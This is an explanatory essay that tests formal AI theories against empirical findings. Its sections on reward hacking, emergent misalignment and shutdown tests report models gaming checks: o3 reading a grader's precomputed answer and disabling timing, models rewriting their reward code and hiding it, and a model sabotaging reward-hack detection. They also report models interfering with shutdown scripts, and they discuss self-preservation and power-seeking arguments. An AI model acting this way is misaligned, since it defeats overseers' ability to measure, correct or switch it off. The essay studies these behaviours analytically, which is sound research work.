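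This is evidence against the claim that language models use that particular prior. Nobody had told the models about the machine, and Ozelim and Zenil accept that a gap is not a sign that the models are irrational. With programs this short, a different machine could give quite different probabilities.

Zenil and colleagues used a test that depends less on the machine. If a mixture gives some simple predictor a weight of 0.1, it needs at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 more bits than that predictor to encode a sequence of any length. Their simple predictor only counted how often each symbol had appeared. They tested 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences generated by short programs. After 24 symbols, the best model needed 4.5 more bits than the simple predictor, and the median model needed 36.5 more. Over 256 symbols, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits for the three best models, as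 it would for a mixture that gave the simple predictor a smaller weight, but it kept growing for others. The models also gave some probability to symbols that could not occur, which explains part of the gap. The result is a serious problem for the defence but doesn't refute it, because Zenil has developed rival methods for estimating complexity and the test did not include the largest commercial models.

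These tests suggest that, to turn the defence into a prediction, its supporters would have to name a machine, or a limit on how far a model may fall behind Solomonoff's predictor, before looking at the results. They would also have to predict something that ordinary statistical learning would not lead us to expect. The digits of π illustrate the difference. Counting the frequencies of digits and short strings is no use for guessing the next digit, but a short program can generate them all, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon get them right. Language models have seen π in their training data, so a fair test would use unfamiliar sequences. Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that look equally random to a statistical compressor but come from programs of different lengths. If models did better on the sequences from shorter programs, and the advantage grew with scale, that would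 support the defence, because a statistical compressor such as gzip could not produce the same result.

Wan and Mei derived one practical prediction from the theory, that the most useful examples to put in a prompt are those on which the model is least confident. Choosing examples this way improved results on several text-classification tasks, especially for smaller models. But machine-learning researchers had been selecting uncertain examples since the 1990s for reasons unrelated to Solomonoff induction, so the improvement is only weak evidence for the theory.

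Hutter's original claim about compression was a better prediction than these later attempts to equate language models with Solomonoff induction. In 2006 he chose a text from an encyclopedia and a scoring method, and predicted that better compression of human knowledge would require something like understanding. The prediction could have failed, because compressors might have kept improving through surface statistics alone. The winners of the Hutter Prize did improve in roughly that way, and none of them can answer questions about the encyclopedia. Large language models can answer such questions, and they also compress text further.

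## Did formal models foresee reward hacking?

Hutter's prediction about compression concerned what machines would be able to do, but theorists also used AIXI to predict how capable machines would behave. One of those predictions, about reward hacking, can now be compared with real systems. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test signal without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. A student who memorises a leaked answer key, for example, is exploiting a flawed test. Reward tampering is more drastic. It means gaining reward by interfering with the process that delivers it, as a student would by breaking into the school's computer and changing the grade. The theorists wrote mostly about tampering, whereas most of the evidence from real systems is about flawed tests.

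### Hutter's robot

In his 2012 overview, Hutter asked readers to picture ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with AIXI for a brain. Its reward would depend on its own condition, such as its battery level, and on rewards and punishments from a teacher. He listed eleven questions about how it would behave in human society and answered about half of them. The robot would learn from its teacher, would probably improve itself, and would probably copy itself if it believed the copies would help. It might kill itself if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after death.

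Hutter compared hacking the reward system to taking drugs. He answered "Likely no" to whether an agent would do it, because the result would be death and therefore little reward in the long run. He also raised the possibility that the agent would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward, but did not say whether it would. He left open whether a pure reward maximiser would be friendly or psychopathic.

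Hutter offered these answers as hints about unexplored questions and did not derive them. His answer that AIXI would not take drugs, meaning hack its own reward, assumes that a robot that did so would stop looking after itself. That assumption is not in the AIXI equation. Next to this answer, he cited a paper that had reached the opposite conclusion.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that sits between the world and an agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace its observations, including its reward, with anything it chooses. Yudkowsky had already argued, according to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, but Ring and Orseau worked out when an agent would do so.

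Suppose honest work yields an average reward of 0.6 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent assigns probability P to having a delusion box. If it tries to program the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least P per step. If it doesn't try, it expects at most 0.6P + (1 − P), since a world without a box might give the full reward of 1. The first amount is larger once P exceeds 1/1.4, or about 71%, so by then the agent will be using the box.

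Ring and Orseau compared four ideal agents, which differ only in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Reward received | Yes | The box can show a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeker | Early success at a goal defined by its observations | Yes | The box can show success sooner than work can bring it about |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | The box can produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
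| Knowledge-seeker | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently | It learns nothing from observations it wrote itself |

Unlike a human addict, the reward maximiser can set its own reward and still reason clearly and take in other information about the world, so Hutter's reason for expecting restraint no longer applies. When Ring and Orseau added the risk that the environment would delete the agent's code, the reward maximiser behaved, under certain conditions, exactly like an agent whose only goal was to survive. They also noted that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not avoid the box, because using it provably raises utility if utility means observed reward.

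*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed avoiding this problem by having the agent calculate utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. Such an agent could recognise that a programmed box changes only the agent's observations. But the designer would have to specify which features of a learned model count as good, and a reward signal is attractive largely because it spares the designer that work.

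Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They depend heavily on the assumption that the agent has already explored enough to be fairly sure that the box exists. AIXI has no general guarantee of exploring that much, and with an unlucky choice of universal machine it might never try the box.

### When tampering pays

A small example shows how the same rule of maximising reward supports both Hutter's answer and Ring and Orseau's. Honest work pays 0.6 per step. Tampering pays nothing during c steps of preparation and 1 per step after that. Over a horizon of m steps, honest work earns 0.6m and tampering earns m − c, so tampering wins when

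m − c > 0.6m, or m > 2.5c

If the preparation takes 100 steps, the break-even horizon is 250 steps. An agent that plans 200 steps ahead works honestly, because honest work earns 120 points and tampering earns 100. If it plans 1,000 steps ahead, it tampers, because tampering earns 900 points and honest work earns 600.

Suppose that people catch the agent at the end of its preparation with probability q and switch it off for good. Tampering is then the better choice only if (1 − q)(m − c) > 0.6m. If q is 20%, the horizon has to exceed 4c, and if q is 40% or more, no horizon is long enough. Hutter's robot almost certainly dies if it hacks its reward, so its q is close to 1. Ring and Orseau's basic agent has a box within easy reach and nobody to stop it, so both c and q are close to zero.

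Both conclusions are valid. The equation supplies the comparison, but c and q depend on the hardware and the people in charge, and the designer chooses m. Predicting that a particular machine will tamper therefore mostly means predicting those three numbers, and no theorem about AIXI gives their values.

### Six assumptions about advanced agents

Ten years after his list, Hutter defended the opposite view. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, he and Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the full argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*.

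Their central example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent could conclude that its reward equals the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Its history fits both explanations, because the two numbers have always matched. An agent that accepts the first explanation improves the world, while one that accepts the second has a reason to take control of the camera.

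The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen explained informally in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that gets 50 turns at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. It can do well only by working out early on what each game rewards.
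2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis whenever the information is worth the cost. With five rewards left to collect and one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other, it would not bother.
3. It has no overwhelming built-in preference for the hypothesis its designers want. A chess program probably fails this condition, because a world that consists of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a planet with a computer that simulates one.
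4. Experiments are cheap. The agent can hold a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the reward follows the paper, the first explanation is wrong.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. A much more capable agent will usually beat a less capable one if winning is possible, so people could not stop it.

Cohen said that the argument pushes uncertainty about the future into the assumptions. This is useful because a critic has to say which assumption fails. But there are six assumptions, and even if each had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be only 53%. At 80% each, it would be 26%.

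A short horizon undermines the fourth assumption for the same reason that it changes the answer in the example with c. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards loses a large share of them to any experiment. Cohen agreed that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way and that such agents are already in use. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had also proposed a design that exploits short-sightedness, in which the agent is sealed in a room with a human operator for each episode and cares only about rewards within that episode. Nearly a decade after DQN, the paper still described tractable approximations of such ideal agents as undiscovered but likely to be feasible.

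### Do trained networks value reward?

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a trained network might not. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a method like DeepSeek's, the network need not receive the reward as an input. The training algorithm uses the reward to set how strongly it reinforces whatever computation produced the answer. If developers reward a robot for picking up trash, they strengthen its tendencies to notice trash, approach it and put it away, but they don't necessarily create a desire for the reward itself. Turner concluded that such agents will not primarily value their reward signal, and that researchers should not treat a reward as a measure of how good an outcome is.

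The objection also affects the calculation about tampering. Training can reinforce only what a network has done, so a network that never tampered during training was never rewarded for it, however much reward tampering would have produced.

Cohen replies that to succeed in an unfamiliar video game, an agent has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation, whatever the observation is called. He accepts that a chess program may pursue nothing but winning. In his terms, such a program overwhelmingly prefers one explanation of its reward, so his third assumption doesn't hold for it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about words when it concerns narrow programs, but for general agents it is about whether they have to infer their goals from feedback as they go along. Language models that write software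 partly fit Cohen's description, since they run tests, read the results and try again.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* adds that even a training method with no concept of an environment can produce a network that reasons about reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, the better one fails 40% of the time and the worse one 80%, and which lever is better changes from time to time. Each failure then doubles the odds that the levers have switched. If those odds start at 1 to 20, they are 16 to 20 after four failures in a row and 32 to 20 after five, so the best simple strategy is to change levers after the fifth. A network trained by Williams's 1992 rule could learn to do this, and its weights would then contain a small procedure for maximising reward.

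This is a sound reply to the claim that trained networks cannot optimise reward. But a network that has learned to change levers has not necessarily learned to consider breaking open the machine to take the money.

Developers can also produce something like a reward-seeker on purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of a model that Anthropic had built as a test case. The model exploits systematic errors in the networks that score answers in place of people, and it conceals this objective. In the original work, one such error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model put chocolate in unsuitable dishes. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective. This work shows that a network can hold such a goal and gives researchers a model to practise on, but it is not evidence that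 ordinary training produces such a goal.

Behaviour alone often cannot show what an agent is pursuing. In a well-known experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right. This looked the same as wanting the coin until the coin was moved. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They train a model further on synthetic documents to give it contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If its behaviour follows these beliefs, a desire for reward is a better explanation than a fixed habit.

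### Cheating on tests

In June 2025 METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of mostly software tasks. On one of the research tasks, it cheated in every run. One likely reason for the higher rate on the research tasks is that o3 could see their scoring code.

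In one test, METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. The model's code searched the running test's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR later asked o3 ten times whether behaviour of this kind fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the behaviour.

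*ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from October 2025, makes cheating easier to count. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the tests for programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails these tests, so every pass counts as cheating. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

Developers have reduced such behaviour without eliminating it. On releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic reported that they were 65% less likely than an earlier model to use shortcuts and loopholes on tasks especially open to them. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a sample of realistic conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's answers as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's. These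 answers included false claims to have finished a task or used a tool, which can earn reward from a careless grader. Each company tested its own models with its own methods, so these figures are better for comparing a company's successive models than for comparing companies.

AIXI deserves little credit for predicting this kind of cheating, because people had already seen it in much simpler systems. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the circuits that evolved was a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. Ring and Orseau themselves mention that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to drive in circles. Any strong search for a high score can find such shortcuts, whether or not the system models where its reward comes from.

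The formal argument was also little help in predicting when trouble would start. When Hear This Idea asked whether less advanced agents might cause smaller versions of the same problem, Cohen doubted that the argument would apply to them, since people would shut off an agent that did anything that looked bad. But when models cheated openly in 2025, companies mostly adjusted the training and kept selling them. In the earlier example's terms, a shortcut in a coding test has a c of a few steps and a q well below 40%, so even an agent with a short horizon can benefit from it.

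### Tampering with the reward itself

Evidence of tampering is much rarer. Carson Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for it directly in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that an unfinished job looked complete. They then gave the model a task it had not been trained on, in which it had access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. In 32,768 trials it rewrote its reward 45 times, and in seven of those it also changed the tests in a way that hid what it had done. A similar model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials.

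These results partly support both sides of the dispute over reward. Networks can generalise from small cheats to real tampering, as Turner's critics would expect. But they did so in only about one trial in 700, even after training that encouraged it, whereas an ideal reward maximiser with easy access to its reward would tamper constantly.

o3's interference with the timer lies near the border between the two kinds of behaviour. It exploited a weakness in one test, but it did so by disabling part of the measurement. However, it acted only to get a better score on the task in front of it. No case described here involved an agent that prepared for a long time and then defended its control over future rewards, so the fifth and sixth of Cohen and Hutter's assumptions remain largely untested by this evidence.

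Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking. It defines a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode, which is a much shorter horizon than that of the agent in the formal argument. It also warns against looking only for this motive, because similar ones are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, an AI that wanted developers to select it for deployment might behave well on a test that a simple reward-seeker would try to exploit.

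### Changes of character

The formal work most clearly failed to foresee that training a language model badly on one narrow task can change its behavior almost everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In later experiments, published in *Nature* in 2026, the figure reached 50% for some models.

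Two comparisons helped isolate the cause. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same flawed code after the team changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It also mattered that the user had not asked for flaws and did not know about them.

In November 2025, Anthropic found that learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in other ways. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to these cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests of unrelated bad behaviour. In half of its responses to simple questions,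 such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary training on human preferences made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on programming tasks. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

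Nothing in the AIXI equation corresponds to these findings. AIXI has a fixed goal and a changing set of hypotheses about its environment. When it discovers that a cheat increases its reward, it revises its predictions about similar actions, but it has no character that the discovery could corrupt. Permission to cheat would affect its behaviour only as information about future rewards. The same is true of Ring and Orseau's agents and Cohen's, because the theorist fixes what each one maximises before learning begins.

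The other half of the theory, Solomonoff's account of prediction, does suggest an explanation. A model that predicts text written by many people has to infer what kind of person is writing. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a malicious author, and that a malicious author is ten times as likely as a helpful one to hide a flaw in code. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three answers the odds are even, and after four they are 10 to 1 in favour. If the user has asked for flawed code, both authors are equally likely to supply it, so the odds don't change. This matches the result for the computer security class and also explains why permission to cheat made Anthropic's model less dangerous.

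But this explanation came after the experiments, and it fits the results badly. By the same arithmetic, 6,000 flawed answers should have made the model almost certain that the author was malicious, yet about four in five of its answers to the selected questions were harmless. In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI identified a pattern of activity inside such models that corresponded to a toxic character. They also found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour, whereas a strict application of Bayes's rule would have required thousands.

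## Did theorems about rational agents foresee power-seeking?

Ring and Orseau's agents go wrong because of the particular quantity each one maximises. Other theorists predicted more broadly that capable agents with almost any goal would try to stay switched on, gather resources and gain control over their surroundings. They call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means. The idea began as an informal argument, and later work turned parts of it into theorems. These are correct, but they assume that agents choose perfectly and that all goals are equally likely. Language models have since done some of what the argument predicted, though mostly for narrower reasons.

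### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that an AI with a harmless goal is not necessarily harmless. He wrote that without special precautions, a robot that only wants to play good chess would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even though its programmers hadn't built in any of these behaviors, because a robot that is switched off wins no games and one with more computing power wins more. It would also protect its goal from being changed, because it would win fewer games if it preferred losing.

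Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to improve themselves, become more rational, preserve their goals, avoid fooling themselves with fake success, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. This definition makes his claim hard to refute, because if a robot lets people switch it off, its designers might have counteracted its drive to protect itself. The definition also leaves open how hard the drives would be to counteract, which matters more in practice than whether they exist.

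### From consistent choices to a utility function

Omohundro assumed that advanced AI systems would act as if they were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. His coherence argument was that an agent that doesn't behave this way wastes resources by its own standards, so self-improvement or competition should remove the fault. The argument relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem about an agent that chooses between gambles and whose preferences meet four conditions.

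- Completeness: given any two gambles, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

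If the preferences meet all four conditions, every outcome can be given a score such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. Suppose A scores 1, C scores 0, and the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and having a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. B must then score 0.7, so the agent will prefer B to a coin flip between A and C, which averages 0.5. The theorem doesn't restrict what A, B and C are, or which of them the agent likes best.

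The usual argument that a capable agent would meet these conditions is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has the fruit it started with and three pence less, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

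This argument works only if a trader offers the right swaps and the agent can't foresee them. It is also weaker against agents whose preferences are incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even when the Paris job pays £100 more. They might swap the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the ordinary Paris job, and end up £100 worse off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent can avoid this certain loss, without completing its preferences, by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that optimisation must produce agents that maximise expected utility, although he assumes such agents in his own proofs.

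In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that does nothing except twitch is perfectly maximising a function that assigns 1 to every possible history in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to all the others. Nobody can pump money out of this robot, and it does not seek power. We therefore can't predict what an agent will do from its coherence alone.

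Defenders reply that people have narrower goals in mind, such as making money or curing a disease, which are about how the world turns out and not about every movement the agent makes. An agent with such a goal does lose something in the fruit trade. The reply is fair, but the prediction now depends on an assumption about what goals are like, which no coherence argument provides.

### Counting end states

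Shah later co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which contains the best-known theorem on the subject and makes such an assumption explicitly. The researchers attached rewards to states of the world and asked what behaviour would usually be best.

A small example illustrates the core of the result. A robot at a fork can go left and switch off for good, or go right and settle permanently in any of three rooms. If the rewards for these four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is the better choice for three-quarters of the possible goals. With n rooms on the right, the fraction is n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 rooms.

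Independence is convenient but unnecessary. Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed over the end states in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in six of these and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They shuffle which states get which rewards in a reward function, then count the versions that favour each choice. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many versions favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

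They also define power, as the average value of the best the agent could do from a state, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

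The corollary about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave, so if the agent could end up in at least two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on one final screen, while a living player can reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to screens therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

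The theorem covers finite environments and exactly optimal policies. It also does not prove the claim that worries people most. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower anyone.

Shah's objection also shows how much the power-seeking result depends on attaching rewards to states. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons three times, and pressing left first disconnects the machine that the buttons control. If the reward depends only on the machine's final state, pressing left first leads to one outcome and pressing right first can lead to as many as four, so random rewards favour right with a probability of 4/5. If the reward depends on the sequence of presses, each first press begins exactly four sequences, and the probability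 falls to 1/2. The agent is as coherent as before, but it no longer tends to keep the machine connected.

### How much power, and for which goals?

Philosophers have since examined how far the result extends. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gave agents random desires and looked for choices that rationality would favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and keeping options open. He thought these gave at best weak support to the fear that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe. Getting rid of people, for example, might close off options, because the agent would have nobody left to interact with.

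Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal stops pursuing it only once it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the original idea. He replaces Turner's rewards with a utility function over final outcomes, drawn at random without favouring any outcome, and defines power as the range of gambles an agent can bring about. His results depend on how one compares two such ranges.

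| The more powerful position offers | An agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and something more | Is more likely to choose it than the other |
| Improvements on the other position in every direction, as extra money or energy might | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A range that would include the other's if the outcomes were relabelled | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |

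Survival usually falls under one of the first two rows, because a living agent can normally achieve the same result as a dead one by choosing to do nothing. Tarsney adds that an agent may accept some risk to gain more power. If its best plan now has a utility of 0.6, and extra resources would raise this to 0.7, it will accept any chance below 1/7 of ending up with 0.

But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. An agent choosing between control of a power station and control of a bank cannot rank them by range alone, because neither range includes the other. Tarsney proves that no general notion of power can rank all of an agent's options, so the theory often yields no prediction without some knowledge of the agent's goals. He thinks it becomes more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to reach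 from there. This is awkward for forecasters, because nobody has observed the situation in which the theory is most useful.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents won't always use a means that would help them. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents want power so strongly that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without trying to obliterate every rival.

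Thorstad also challenges the counting by replacing the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three rooms on the right, the same reasoning makes Dreamland the better choice with a probability of 9/12. Anyone who accepts the theorem as a forecast could therefore make the robot safe by adding more states to Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all nine states as much the same, but an agent might also regard the three rooms as much the same, which would undermine the original argument. The objection doesn't affect the theorem's mathematics, but it does rule out using the theorem as a forecast unless someone can say which states a real agent would distinguish.

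### When training chooses the goals

Developers do not draw goals at random, and small changes to that assumption greatly change the result. If training makes the robot prefer being switched off on request to any other outcome 90% of the time, and leaves its goals random otherwise, the chance that it avoids shutdown at the fork falls from 75% to 7.5%. If the robot instead learns to care only about something that all three rooms offer equally, it compares just two values, one for shutdown and one for the rooms, and the chance is 50%. But a robot trained to finish jobs that it can do in only one of those rooms will avoid shutdown nearly every time.

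Tarsney answers that the theorems describe a default, and that before deploying a system, developers can't be very confident that they have trained that default out. He leaves open whether training methods can remove it.

Trained systems also fall short of optimal behaviour. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal policies. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, a state with three permanent options has an average best value of 3/4 and a dead end has 1/2. An agent that always gets within 0.05 of the best value still does at least 0.2 better on average from the first state than from the dead end. If it could fall short by 0.25 or more, it would no longer be guaranteed to do better from the first state.

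Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of Google DeepMind modelled real training more closely in 2023. Many different goals would explain an agent's behaviour in training equally well. They assumed that the agent's goal is chosen at random from these, and showed that under some further conditions the agent would still tend to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result therefore assumes randomness only in the part of the goal that training leaves undetermined. But networks do not settle that part at random, because they are biased towards simple patterns, and language models also start from what they learned about people. Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents pursue, has since distanced himself from attempts to apply his theorem to trained networks.

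### An agent that accepts shutdown

If agents resist shutdown by default, a designer could try to write a utility function that removes this resistance. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford attempted this in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or switch it off. Their test case was an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, build the same shutdown behavior into any machine it creates, and otherwise do its task.

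The obvious design gives the agent one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down once its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 from finishing its task and 10 from shutting down. A press would then lower its expected utility by 90, so it has a reason to hide the button. If the designer raises the reward for shutting down to 200, the agent has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it.

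Armstrong proposed making the two amounts equal. After a press, the agent receives a bonus of 90, exactly what it lost, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. But an indifferent agent also won't give up even one unit of utility to repair a broken button, or to give the next machine it builds a button of its own. And since a press never lowers its utility, it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it might begin an operation that is dangerous to abandon halfway.

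Soares and colleagues proved these properties for a simple model and concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their conditions. This falls short of an impossibility theorem, though people sometimes cite it as one. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley later showed that a robot can have an incentive to keep its off switch working if it is unsure whether its plan is good for its owner. Suppose it thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, it expects 6 − 4 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, it expects 6, so it prefers to keep the switch working. The incentive weakens if the owner makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows best. Thornley has proposed another approach, which uses the gap he found in the money-pump argument to design agents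 that have no preference between being switched off earlier and later.

The same branch of mathematics can thus describe agents that resist shutdown, invite it, ignore it or welcome it. The results help designers by showing exactly how a plausible fix fails, but they don't show which of these agents training will produce.

### Shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a US non-profit, tested language models for shutdown resistance in 2025. Each model had to solve a few simple maths problems, one at a time, on a computer that it controlled by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could alter the program that carried out the shutdown. In early runs with an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered 7 times out of 100.

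Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, but they had not been told which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped completely in the models they tested.

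Palisade then ran a much larger study, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and many versions of the wording. Clearer instructions reduced resistance in most models, but some still interfered with shutdown, up to 97% of the time. Models resisted more when the prompt suggested that they would never run again. They were also less likely to comply when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, which developers use for their most authoritative instructions. This last result is hard to explain if the models were carefully trying to follow whoever had the most authority.

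These tests partly support Omohundro's mechanism, since a model that is off cannot finish its problems and some models acted to prevent shutdown. They give almost no support to Turner's theorem, because every model was given the same goal, which happened to conflict with shutdown. Nobody sampled a wide range of goals and found that most of them led to resistance. The large effect of wording also suggests that many models were settling a conflict between instructions, which can look like resistance to shutdown. The effect of "never run again" might reflect a wish to survive, or imitation of the many stories in which machines have one.

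### Do language models have consistent preferences?

If the coherence argument is right, more capable systems should have more consistent preferences. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving some money or saving an endangered species. They asked each question several times in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome.

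Their statistical method treats each utility as an average with random variation around it. If two outcomes have averages that differ by 1, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. A good fit means a single scale explains most of the choices. As the models' scores on a general-knowledge exam rose, the fit improved and cycles like the one in the fruit example became rarer. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight ways to answer three questions are circular. The most capable models produced one less than 1% of the time. They also tended to value gambles at roughly the average utility of the possible results.

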